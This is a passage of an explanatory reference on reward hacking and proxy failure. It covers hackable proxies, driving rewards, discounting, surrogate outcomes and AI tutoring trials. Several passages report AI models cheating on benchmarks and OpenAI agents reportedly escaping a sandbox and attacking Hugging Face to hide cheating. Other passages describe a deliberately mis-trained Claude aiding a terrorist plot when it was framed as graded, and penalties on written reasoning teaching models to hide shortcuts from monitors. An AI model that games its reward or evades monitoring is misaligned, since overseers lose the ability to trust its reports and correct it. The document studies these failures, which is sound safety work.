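Moving one more hour from upkeep to selling changes the true value by about 1/x − 1/(100 − x), where x is the number of hours spent selling. The owner therefore gains from each hour the manager moves until selling reaches 50 hours, and loses from each one after that. By 80 hours the whole gain has gone, although the reward has quadrupled. The reward rises by one with every hour moved, so it doesn't show where the turning point is.

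A careful owner might have tested the reward against past records. If earlier managers spent between 10 and 40 hours on selling, the reward would have passed perfectly, because value rose with selling time, from 6.80 at 10 hours to 7.38 at 20, 7.65 at 30 and 7.78 at 40. But a correlation found in one range of behaviour may not hold outside it, and a system trained for a high score tends to leave that range.

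### Criteria that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot's reward counts only some of them. They assume that:

- the person always prefers more of any attribute;
- resources are limited, so that past some point more of one attribute means less of another;
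- the robot keeps going until its reward is as high as it can get;
- a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person;
- at least one attribute missing from the reward can fall very low.

Under these conditions, any fixed reward that omits something the person values eventually makes them worse off, with no limit on how much. This holds whichever attributes the reward includes and however the robot increases it, because as long as some of an omitted attribute remains, the robot can trade a little of it for more of an included one. One example is a system that recommends content, where the designer values advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. When the reward was based on the first two, total value rose, levelled off and then fell. It eventually fell with every other pair as well.

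Economists know the problem from pay schemes that reward whatever an employer can measure, a link that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also draws.

The amount of harm depends heavily on the fourth and fifth assumptions. The shop's value falls without limit as upkeep approaches zero because its formula uses the logarithm of upkeep, which has no lower limit. With square roots instead of logarithms, value would start at 13.4, peak at 14.1 and end at 10 when upkeep gets no time, a real but limited loss. If an hour of selling could fully replace an hour of upkeep, the true value would be x + y, and training on x would do no harm. Someone deciding what to leave out of a criterion therefore needs to know whether more of what it measures could make up for losing what it omits.

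### How close a proxy has to be

Counting selling hours is a crude proxy, and a better one might be safe. Skalse and colleagues worked out what safety would require. Let J(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns. Over a given set of policies, a proxy is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

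A proxy is unhackable if raising it never makes the true result worse. A reward that gives every policy the same total meets this condition, but a learner gets no information from it, so Skalse and colleagues call it trivial. Their main result is that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

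The cleaning robot described earlier seems to be a counterexample only because it either cleaned a room or didn't. Under that restriction, a reward that counted the attic and the bedroom but omitted the kitchen did no harm. Suppose the robot can also clean a room on some days and skip it on others. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, earns 1 on the proxy and 1 in true value. A robot that cleans the attic nine days in ten and the kitchen every day earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 in true value, so the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order.

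The general reason is easiest to see for policies that can start with a coin toss. Suppose a useful proxy never conflicts with the true reward. Then one policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. Using a weighted coin to choose between these two gives a mixture with any chance of the best policy from 0% to 100%. Suppose some other policy matches the 60% mixture on the proxy and the 80% mixture on the true reward. The 70% mixture then scores higher than that policy on the proxy but lower on the true reward, which is a conflict. Avoiding conflicts requires the two percentages to be equal for every policy, so both measures must rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues use a different argument to extend the result to policies that cannot remember an initial coin toss.

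Restricting the set of policies helps only if the restriction is severe. The result still holds for policies that score close to the top of the proxy, and for policies that hardly ever act at random. It fails for a finite list of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists, even one that rates some policies as equal when the true reward does not. This suggests that a measure can be good enough for choosing among a few finished systems and still be unsafe to train on.

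The definition is strict because a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training never comes near them. Skalse and colleagues concede that it is "arguably too strict", since a robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a better definition would cover only reasonable proxies and specify how low the true result must fall to count as hacking.

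So experiments are needed to find out how often hacking happens. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees. For each environment, they drew a true reward at random and made a series of proxies by mixing in more and more of a second random reward. They then trained on each proxy with increasing intensity. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward was lower at full intensity than it had been at some lower intensity. Because nobody designed these proxies for a purpose, the figure is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail.

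Current language models cheat at very different rates. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the best model cheated less than 1% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

### Hand-written rewards for driving

Driving is a good test of how well people write criteria by hand, because almost everyone agrees on the basics. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. They devised eight checks that anyone can apply to a reward before or during training. Five of the checks produced counts, and the totals differ because some checks needed details that only some publications or their authors supplied.

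| Fault | Rewards with the fault |
|---|---|
| Pays for a style of driving as well as for results | 13 of 19 |
| Scores a crash halfway through the trip above staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Accepts driving no safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's | 9 of 9 |
| Came out of trial and error | 8 of 8 |
| Appeared without a full description of the task | 9 of 10 |

The other three checks are for loopholes the trained car has found, results the reward omits (such as passenger comfort), and results the reward counts twice.

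Rewarding a driving style is the same kind of partial credit that went wrong in the boat race. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Another gave credit for staying near the centre of the track, and its designers reported that the car did so even where a different line was better.

If a hypothetical reward gives a car one point for each per cent of the route it covers and deducts 20 points for a crash, crashing halfway scores 30 points, while staying parked scores 0. Raising the penalty to 150 lowers the score for that crash to −100, below the score for staying parked. But a completed trip scores 100, so a car that crashes halfway on slightly fewer than half its trips still scores better on average than a parked one. The penalty would have to be about ten million points for staying parked to score better unless the car completes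 at least 100,000 trips for each crash. Knox and colleagues ran this calculation on the nine published rewards for which they had enough detail. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk teenagers would have scored better than a parked one.

These were research projects, and one of them trained a car for a racing game, where crashes matter less. A small penalty may also be useful early in training, because a system that loses millions of points for each crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper size as the driving improves.

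Trial and error is probably the most important item in the table. A designer writes a reward, watches what the car learns, adjusts the weights and repeats this until the driving looks right. This removes the obvious loopholes, and Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic ones. But it only shows that the reward works for that learning algorithm after that much training, and Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train for longer with the final version. The shop owner would make the same mistake if they approved the reward when selling had reached 40 hours and then let training continue. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive alternative to the eight checks, and described it as impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages unwanted behaviour.

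Knox and two co-authors have since examined the scoring of a July 2026 OpenAI test in which AI agents reportedly broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to hide that they had cheated. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports that an agent that couldn't answer got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so cheating could gain marks but never lose them. Most people would rank admitting failure above being caught cheating, so the scoring fails the same simple comparison as the rewards that ranked a crash above a parked car. Knox thinks the scoring was probably one of the causes of the incident.

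The effects of bad scoring can spread to other tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained on the tasks with the worst scoring they could find. The model cheated on all sorts of graded work. It still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but it would help if the prompt presented the request as a graded task.

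### Penalties that apply only to what shows

An obvious repair is to subtract points for the unwanted behaviour, but a penalty can apply only to behaviour the grader detects. Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to look for cheating. If the reward subtracts points whenever this reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model will probably mention shortcuts less often, but that alone doesn't show that it takes fewer of them.

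A model can avoid a penalty for shortcuts by giving them up or by no longer writing about them, but only the second option lets it keep the reward they earn. Baum (2026) argues more generally in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can favour breaking a rule whenever doing so earns more, after expected penalties, than obeying it. If a shortcut earns one point and carries a five-point penalty when the grader catches it, taking it raises the expected score as long as the grader catches fewer than one in five. A larger penalty makes shortcuts less rewarding but also increases the benefit of avoiding detection.

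Google tries to keep its monitors out of the reward so that the model's written reasoning stays useful. According to the company's safety report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google uses the monitors' findings to repair its training tasks but avoids training the model against the monitors. A measure stays informative for longer when nobody trains on it, though Mowshowitz suspects that indirect pressure may still be making the reasoning harder to monitor.

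### Stopping early

If the true result rises before it falls, training could stop before the fall. Karwowski and colleagues devised a rule for this, based on a geometric picture. Each policy is a point, placed according to how often the policy takes each action in each situation. All the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Each reward is a direction, and training moves the policy as far as possible in the direction of the proxy reward. The true reward is another direction, at some angle to the proxy.

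Inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward, provided the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. When the policy reaches a face, it has to change direction and move along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. They can then stop training as soon as its direction is more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's, because continuing could lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rule prevents such a fall. Because the rule guards against the worst case, it can stop training when continuing would have done no harm.

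The weak point is θ, because a designer who can't write down the true reward will rarely know how far the proxy is from it. An easier method is to measure the true result now and then, and stop when it falls. The shop owner could pay an inspector to assess the whole shop after every ten hours moved. Even if inspections are too slow and expensive to train on, they can be frequent enough to show when to stop. But if the shop already spends 60 hours on selling when training starts, every step does harm, so it would be better not to train on the proxy at all.

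### Limiting how far the policy moves

The training formula at the start of this reference penalises the policy for moving away from the original model, which keeps it near behaviour for which people have checked the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this penalty works depends on how often the reward contains enormous errors. Errors have a light tail if huge ones almost never occur, as with extremes in people's heights, and a heavy tail if huge ones are uncommon but do occur, as with extremes in people's wealth.

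Suppose the chance of an error of size E or more is about 1/E², which is a heavy tail. The original model then produces a response that the reward overrates by a million points about once in a trillion attempts. Training could raise that chance to one in a thousand. The average reward would go up by about 1,000 points. The movement penalty, before any weighting, would go up by roughly

$$0.001 \times \ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.02$$

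The model would behave as before 99.9% of the time, so it would be no more useful, but its average reward would be very high. Even larger errors add more reward for each point of penalty, so no fixed weight on the penalty prevents this. If the errors have a light tail, as in a bell curve, the same change adds far more to the penalty than to the reward. With a standard deviation of one point, for example, raising the chance of a 1,000-point error to one in a thousand adds one point to the average reward and about 500 to the penalty.

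When the tail is light, Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty can make the model as useful as one likes. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, which is good news for the usual practice. They warn that later sources of reward may not, because heavy tails are common in the real world. The favourable result also assumes that the reward's errors are unrelated to true quality. In the shop they are related, because the reward goes wrong as upkeep disappears. A movement penalty could hold the manager near 50 hours, but only if the owner gave it the right weight, which would require knowing that 50 was the place to stop.

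### Revising the measure

Designers can also change the reward as failures appear, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work even if no version of the reward covers everything. At each review, the designer rewards whichever attributes matter most at that moment. With 20 hours of selling and 80 of upkeep, an extra hour of selling adds about 1/20 to the true value and an extra hour of upkeep about 1/80, so the owner rewards selling. At 50 hours each, the two are equal and the owner stops. If the shop instead had 90 hours of selling and 10 of upkeep, the owner would reward upkeep.

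The guarantee holds only if the robot never gives up one attribute without gaining another, changes things slowly compared with the time between reviews, and does not interfere with the reviews. If it can waste resources this way, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the reward is a real gain. In the shop, this would hold upkeep at 80 hours and selling at 20, which is safe but achieves nothing. The approach is more useful where some resources are idle, but the robot would need to protect things that nobody had thought to list.

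*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a more modest guarantee. It uses feedback to adjust a proxy and proves that the repaired proxy is unhackable over a set of two policies, the one that scores best on it and a trusted reference policy. If the new policy scores higher than the reference on the repaired proxy, it is therefore no worse under the true reward. The proof does not cover how the repaired proxy ranks other policies, but a developer deciding whether to replace an existing system mainly needs that one comparison.

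All these revisions depend on somebody seeing the damage between reviews. An owner who inspects the shop every month can correct the reward for problems that appear within a month, but neglecting the roof may not cause a leak for years.

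## When short-term gains cause long-term harm

A shop manager who cancels the yearly roof inspection saves money at once, and the owner may pay for a flood three years later. The manager's score can leave out the flood for any of three reasons:

- The scoring has stopped. The score is this year's profit, and the flood comes after the year ends.
- The score discounts the future. It covers every year but counts each later one for less, so that by year three a flood makes little difference.
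- The score uses an early measurement that is a bad guide to the later outcome. The owner can't wait three years, so the manager earns points for dry ceilings this winter, and ceilings can stay dry for a long time under a failing roof.

These causes need different remedies. Measuring results for ten years doesn't help if discounting gives year three almost no weight. An owner who pays for dry ceilings needs a better measurement, such as a surveyor's report.

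### Harm that arrives after the scoring stops

Suppose an action is worth +1 today and −10 on day 500. Its total score is +1 over the first 499 days and −9 over 500. More training on the 499-day score won't teach a system to avoid the action, because that score leaves out the −10.

The reward used to train a chatbot usually scores one complete response, so later effects count only if the scorer foresees them. A rating given at the end of a conversation can also reward advice that later harms the user.

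Designers choose where to put the cut-off, and their choice affects other people. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, notes that laboratory researchers often adjust the length of the scored period until the agent behaves as they want. In the real world, the same adjustment can push harm outside the scored period. A driverless car told to minimise travel time will drive differently depending on whether its task is to stay in a lane, cross a busy intersection or get across a city, and each version may harm the city in different ways.

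Measuring success over a longer period still misses harm to people the score doesn't cover. In CHAI's example, training a news recommender to get clicks may lead editors to write more sensational headlines.

A longer period also makes the score less timely, because a ten-year score takes ten years to arrive.

### How a discount hides distant harm

A system that runs a shop has no natural final step, so its designer can't simply add up the rewards until the end. The usual solution is a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

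$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The learner tries to make G as large as possible. An action worth +1 now and −10 after 500 steps contributes 1 − 10γ⁵⁰⁰, which depends heavily on γ:

| Discount per step | Weight on step 500 | Score of the action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0066 | +0.93 |
| 0.995 | 0.082 | +0.18 |
| 0.999 | 0.61 | −5.1 |
| 1 (no discount) | 1 | −9 |

The learner takes the action when the discount factor is 0.99 and avoids it when the discount factor is 0.999. The action's score changes sign at about 0.9954, so a difference in the third decimal place determines whether the long-term harm outweighs the short-term gain.

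The effect of a given γ also depends on the length of a step. If a step is a day, 0.99 leaves a reward with under 3% of its value after a year, and most shop owners are far more patient than that. An owner who values next year's money at 5% less than this year's would need a daily factor of about 0.99986, and the action would then score −8.3. If a step is a minute, 500 steps take a little over eight hours. A designer who reused 0.99 from a video game in a shop would be making a large decision about how much the future counts, perhaps without noticing.

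Setting γ very close to 1 means the learner needs more trials. Suppose each step adds independent random variation to the reward, with a variance of 1. The variance of G is then 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999. The learner therefore needs roughly ten times as many trials at 0.999 as at 0.99 to notice that an action is worth one extra point now. Designers often choose a discount to make learning feasible, and that choice need not reflect how much anyone cares about the future.

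### Using an early measurement in place of a late outcome

When nobody can wait for the outcome, the remaining option is a surrogate, an early measurement used in its place. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition in 1989 for when this is legitimate. Let W be the action or treatment, S the early measurement, Y the late outcome and X whatever researchers knew about each person beforehand. Prentice's condition is

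$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

Once S and X are known, also knowing the treatment does not help predict the outcome. In the cancer example, this means the treatment can affect survival only through the tumour, so treated and untreated patients with the same background and tumour size must have the same chance of survival on average.

*On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) explains that the condition can fail even when the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurement, if some unmeasured factor affects both. Suppose a course raises test scores, higher scores lead to higher earnings, and the course does nothing else, but ambition also raises both scores and earnings. Of two students with the same score, the one who didn't take the course is probably more ambitious, and will probably earn more. So even when a student's score is known,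 knowing whether they took the course still helps predict their earnings.

A single early measurement rarely captures every route. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They start with two sets of data. One is an experiment that records the treatment and the early measurements but is too recent to have late outcomes. The other is a set of older records with the early measurements and the late outcomes but no information about the treatment. The surrogate index is the late outcome that the older records predict for someone with given early measurements and background:

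$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x,\ \text{older records}\,]$$

Researchers compute this prediction for everyone in the experiment. If assignment was random, the estimated long-term effect is the average prediction for treated people minus the average for untreated people.

A study of smaller school classes could use graduation as the late outcome and mathematics and reading scores as the early measurements. Suppose each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of graduating in the older records, and each extra point in reading with a 0.6 percentage point higher chance. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, the index predicts that the graduation rate will rise by 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 percentage points. The weights come from data about graduation, so nobody has to guess how much reading matters compared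 with mathematics.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: after allowing for known background, the treated and untreated groups differ only in the treatment. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: Prentice's condition holds for the early measurements taken together.
- Comparability: the early measurements predict the late outcome in the experiment just as they did in the older records.

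Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't use the two data sets to test whether these assumptions are true together, because neither set contains both the treatment and the late outcome. To test this, they have to wait for the treatment's late outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested whether early data could predict a programme's long-term effect, using a trial whose long-term results were already known. GAIN was a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A trial in Riverside gave 4,405 people access to it and left 1,040 without. Over nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set this result aside and estimated it from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments, using records of 13,725 people from three other places to relate early outcomes to later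 ones. Their estimate came close to the nine-year result. The programme's effect faded over time, so an analyst who assumed that the early gains would last would have overestimated its long-term effect.

The standard error of the estimate was also 35% smaller than that of the direct nine-year measurement. However, this smaller error is accurate only if the assumptions hold, and it doesn't include the uncertainty about whether they do.

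### A good reading and a higher death rate

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard example of a surrogate that failed. Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra beats. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so it was reasonable to expect those drugs to save lives.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the investigators tested this. They recruited 2,309 patients with frequent extra beats and few or no symptoms, and first gave each of them a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. It did in 1,727 patients (75%), and only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. Everyone who received a drug in the main trial had therefore already responded well to it by this measure.

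After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). At the placebo rate, about 26 of the 755 would have died, so the drugs probably killed about 37 people.

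Prentice's condition helps explain what went wrong. A damaged heart may cause both extra beats and sudden death, in which case suppressing the beats would leave the damage untreated. That could explain why the drugs didn't help, but not the extra deaths, which mean that the drugs also harmed patients in some way that counting extra beats didn't detect. The investigators could not say how the drugs caused this harm.

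An AI system rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have learned to prescribe these drugs. The reward would not have discouraged this, since the patients' readings were good and the deaths came months later. Older records would not have helped either, because patients with fewer extra beats in those records had lived longer.

### How training can break a surrogate

A surrogate is a kind of proxy, and training can break it like any other. Write the true late effect of an action as

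$$\text{late effect} = b \times (\text{effect on the early measurement}) + d$$

Here b is the weight from the older records, and d is the action's effect through all other routes. The index includes only the term with b. Prentice's condition makes d zero, and the comparability assumption keeps b the same.

Athey and colleagues give the example of using clicks on an advertisement as a surrogate for sales. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted sales. Suppose every 100 extra clicks used to bring 5 sales. An informative advertisement gains 100 clicks and 5 sales, while a misleading one gains 400 clicks and no sales. The index, which predicts sales from clicks, would predict 5 sales for the informative advertisement and 20 for the misleading one, so a system trained on the index would favor the misleading one.

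*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. A platform may find from past experiments that changes which brought users back on day 7 also kept them active on day 60. It could then raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days. The visits would be real but would no longer be a sign that people liked the service.

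Adding more measurements makes an index harder to game. Someone who clicks on a misleading advertisement tends to leave the site quickly, so an index that includes time on the site should detect much of the deception. Athey and colleagues make the same point about teaching to the test, which is harder when there are several different tests. More measurements only reduce the problem, though, because a strong learner can look for actions that raise all of them together.

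Hidden common causes are a problem even before training starts. People with a lot of free time use a platform more this week and also stay with it longer, so estimates from older records overstate how much this week's use affects retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a change raises early engagement but lowers long-term retention. That paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) both develop estimates that allow for hidden common causes but require further assumptions.

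Optimising a surrogate index sometimes works. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for targeting customers, judged by revenue over 18 months. A rule that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the company's existing practice. A rule that maximised a surrogate index did better, with results similar to those of a rule fitted to the true 18-month revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison had too little data to detect a modest difference. The rules could only choose how to treat each customer, not invent new kinds of offer, which presumably left them few ways to exploit the index.

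### Practice scores and exam scores

Teaching is an obvious place to look for this problem in AI, because a tutor's help affects a student's work immediately, while the learning shows up later. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

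The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a tutor based on the same model, but its instructions included the correct solutions, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an order to give hints instead of answers. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine the average for the classes without AI with the estimated effect of each tool.

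| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had little effect on exam scores. If practice scores had been a valid surrogate for learning, the tutor's students would have done much better than everyone else on the exam.

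Bastani and colleagues found evidence that the plain chatbot's effect came mainly from students copying its answers instead of working them out. They also considered its errors as an explanation, since it was often wrong. When they asked it the students' most common question ("What is the answer?"), it gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Asking the students would not have revealed the harm, because those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

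The trial is better evidence that practice scores can mislead than that the harm lasts. The exam came in the same session as the practice, so it doesn't show what the students knew a month later. The tutor's design avoided the damage, but students who used it did no better on the exam than those with books and notes. A developer who trained a tutor on practice scores would still have counted this one as a great success.

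*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in adults with a newer model. In one experiment, people worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, after which it disappeared without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. This comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and someone who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by asking the AI.

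They fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The harm also seemed to depend on how people used the AI. Those who mostly asked it for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems, those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who had the AI but said they didn't use it solved 89%. People chose how to use it, so part of this difference may reflect differences between the people themselves. Each experiment lasted about a quarter of an hour, and people earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had little reason to persist.

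Other trials, all with tools designed for learning, have had better results. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested an AI tutor with 165 students at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked and edited each message before sending it. Students who used the AI tutor did at least as well on every measure of learning as those who chatted with human tutors alone.

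Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month programming course in ten high schools in Taipei and analysed the results of 770 students. Everyone had the same chatbot tutor. Half worked through a fixed series of problems, and for the other half an algorithm chose how difficult the next problem should be. The algorithm estimated how well each student had mastered the topic, using signs such as the number of serious attempts a problem took and the quality of the student's questions to the chatbot. Unlike a practice score, this estimate doesn't automatically go up when the student gets an answer from the chatbot. The algorithm then simulated many possible series of problems and picked the one with the best predicted performance. Students in this group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others in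 a written exam without AI. Because both groups had the chatbot, the trial can't show whether the chatbot itself helped, but it does show a system optimising an early estimate of learning and improving the later result.

### Fast code and complicated code

Software teams face the same tradeoff between quick output and later problems. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had adopted Cursor, an editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. They found these projects and their adoption dates using a settings file that Cursor users can add to a project.

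Cursor was not assigned to projects at random, so He and colleagues found 1,380 similar projects without that file for comparison, matched by features such as age, recent activity and programming language. They estimated how each adopting project would have developed without Cursor, and compared this with what happened. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths if neither had adopted Cursor, and before adoption their paths were close enough to parallel to pass the usual statistical test.

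In the first month, Cursor adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%, and code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is for a person to follow, rose by 42%. Both of these increases lasted, so a team that judged Cursor by its first month would have seen the speed but missed the lasting harm to its code.

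The earlier speed may have partly caused the later slowdown. Across all the projects, those whose code became more complex or gathered more warnings added fewer lines the following month. But He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's benefit, and it rose by much less. They think many developers also became frustrated with the tool and stopped using it, which would end the gain even if the code had not become worse.

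Much of the increase in warnings and complexity came from having more code. With project size and pace held constant, adopting Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. That is a fairly small drawback for a tool that writes code much faster, but a team still has to maintain the extra code.

The study covers tools from 2024 and 2025, and current agents are far more capable. It also did not directly measure long-term harm, such as failures or the cost of repairs. Complexity is a surrogate for that harm, and researchers designed the measure for code that people write and maintain. If agents do most of the maintenance, it may matter less that code is hard for a person to follow, or it may matter only when an agent fails and a person has to take over.

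### Actions that cost now and pay later

Judging by early results can also make a learner reject actions that are worthwhile in the long run. Suppose the signs in the earlier example are reversed, so that an action brings a reward of −1 now and +10 after 500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the action scores −0.93 and the learner rejects it. With a factor of 0.999, it scores +5.1. Similarly, a manager judged only on this year's results has no incentive to replace a roof if the benefits come in later years.

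Sigerson and colleagues collected examples from online platforms. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications, and they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Both companies would have cancelled these changes if they had judged them by the first weeks.

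In another experiment, Facebook removed some of the quality checks, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures, and they saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users.

In education, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students. Those with AI support worked through fewer questions, because the AI made them spend longer on the ones they got wrong. Judged by the number of questions attempted, the AI support looked like a failure. On a test a week later, students who had the AI and also had to show mastery before moving on did somewhat better on part of the material they had practised. This gain was only marginally significant, so it is only suggestive, but it is in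 the opposite direction from the earlier result.

The experts at the workshop thought that published work overstates how common these reversals are, and most did not regard them as a widespread problem. They said that a change's early effect on the outcome the platform is trying to improve, such as daily users, usually has the same sign as its late effect and is hard to beat as a predictor of it. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find an experiment in which a clear result in one direction later became a clear result in the other. Effects change in size more often than in direction. At Pinterest, a new badge in the app raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run.

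*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports results from Netflix, where an A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions of the service. Conclusions from a surrogate index matched the two-month results about 95% of the time, but agreement was easy because most of the tests found no clear effect. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% had a clear benefit after two months, but the index identified only 65% of all the changes with such a benefit. Two months is also short, given that Facebook's quality experiment took up to two years to reverse.

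This reassurance may not carry over to AI systems trained for a high score. Employees devised the platforms' changes, usually as small adjustments to an existing service, and no algorithm searched for the change that would raise the short-term metric most. The platforms also measured long-term success by their own use and revenue, so a change that harmed people by keeping them on a site could look good in both the short and long term.

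Judging by early results also biases the evidence about reversals. Platforms tend to stop experiments that start badly, so they have few records of bad starts that might have turned out well. Sigerson and colleagues recommend running at least some experiments for a long time, because nobody can check a surrogate without late outcomes to compare it with. Even a few long experiments can reveal a bad surrogate. Some of them would have to test changes that looked like failures in the first month, and the company would have to be willing to keep funding them. If even a few long experiments are impossible, a designer can try to simulate the later consequences, but the simulation also needs to be checked against late outcomes.

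## Inferring the criterion from what people do

In the methods so far, designers wrote the reward by hand or picked something to measure. They can also try to infer the reward from people's behaviour. Few drivers could write a formula for a good route, but each trip reflects some trade-off between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that would explain such choices.

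In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers working with Google Maps data estimated a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and the quality of recommended routes improved by 16–24%.

Copying people's choices would be simpler, but it helps little in situations nobody has faced. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics, where a closely related method developed independently. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so past sales don't show what Danes would do if the tax fell. Economists estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then simulated other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue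 and cut emissions.

### From choices to a reward

The usual assumption is that people choose better actions more often, but not always. The probability of choosing action a is

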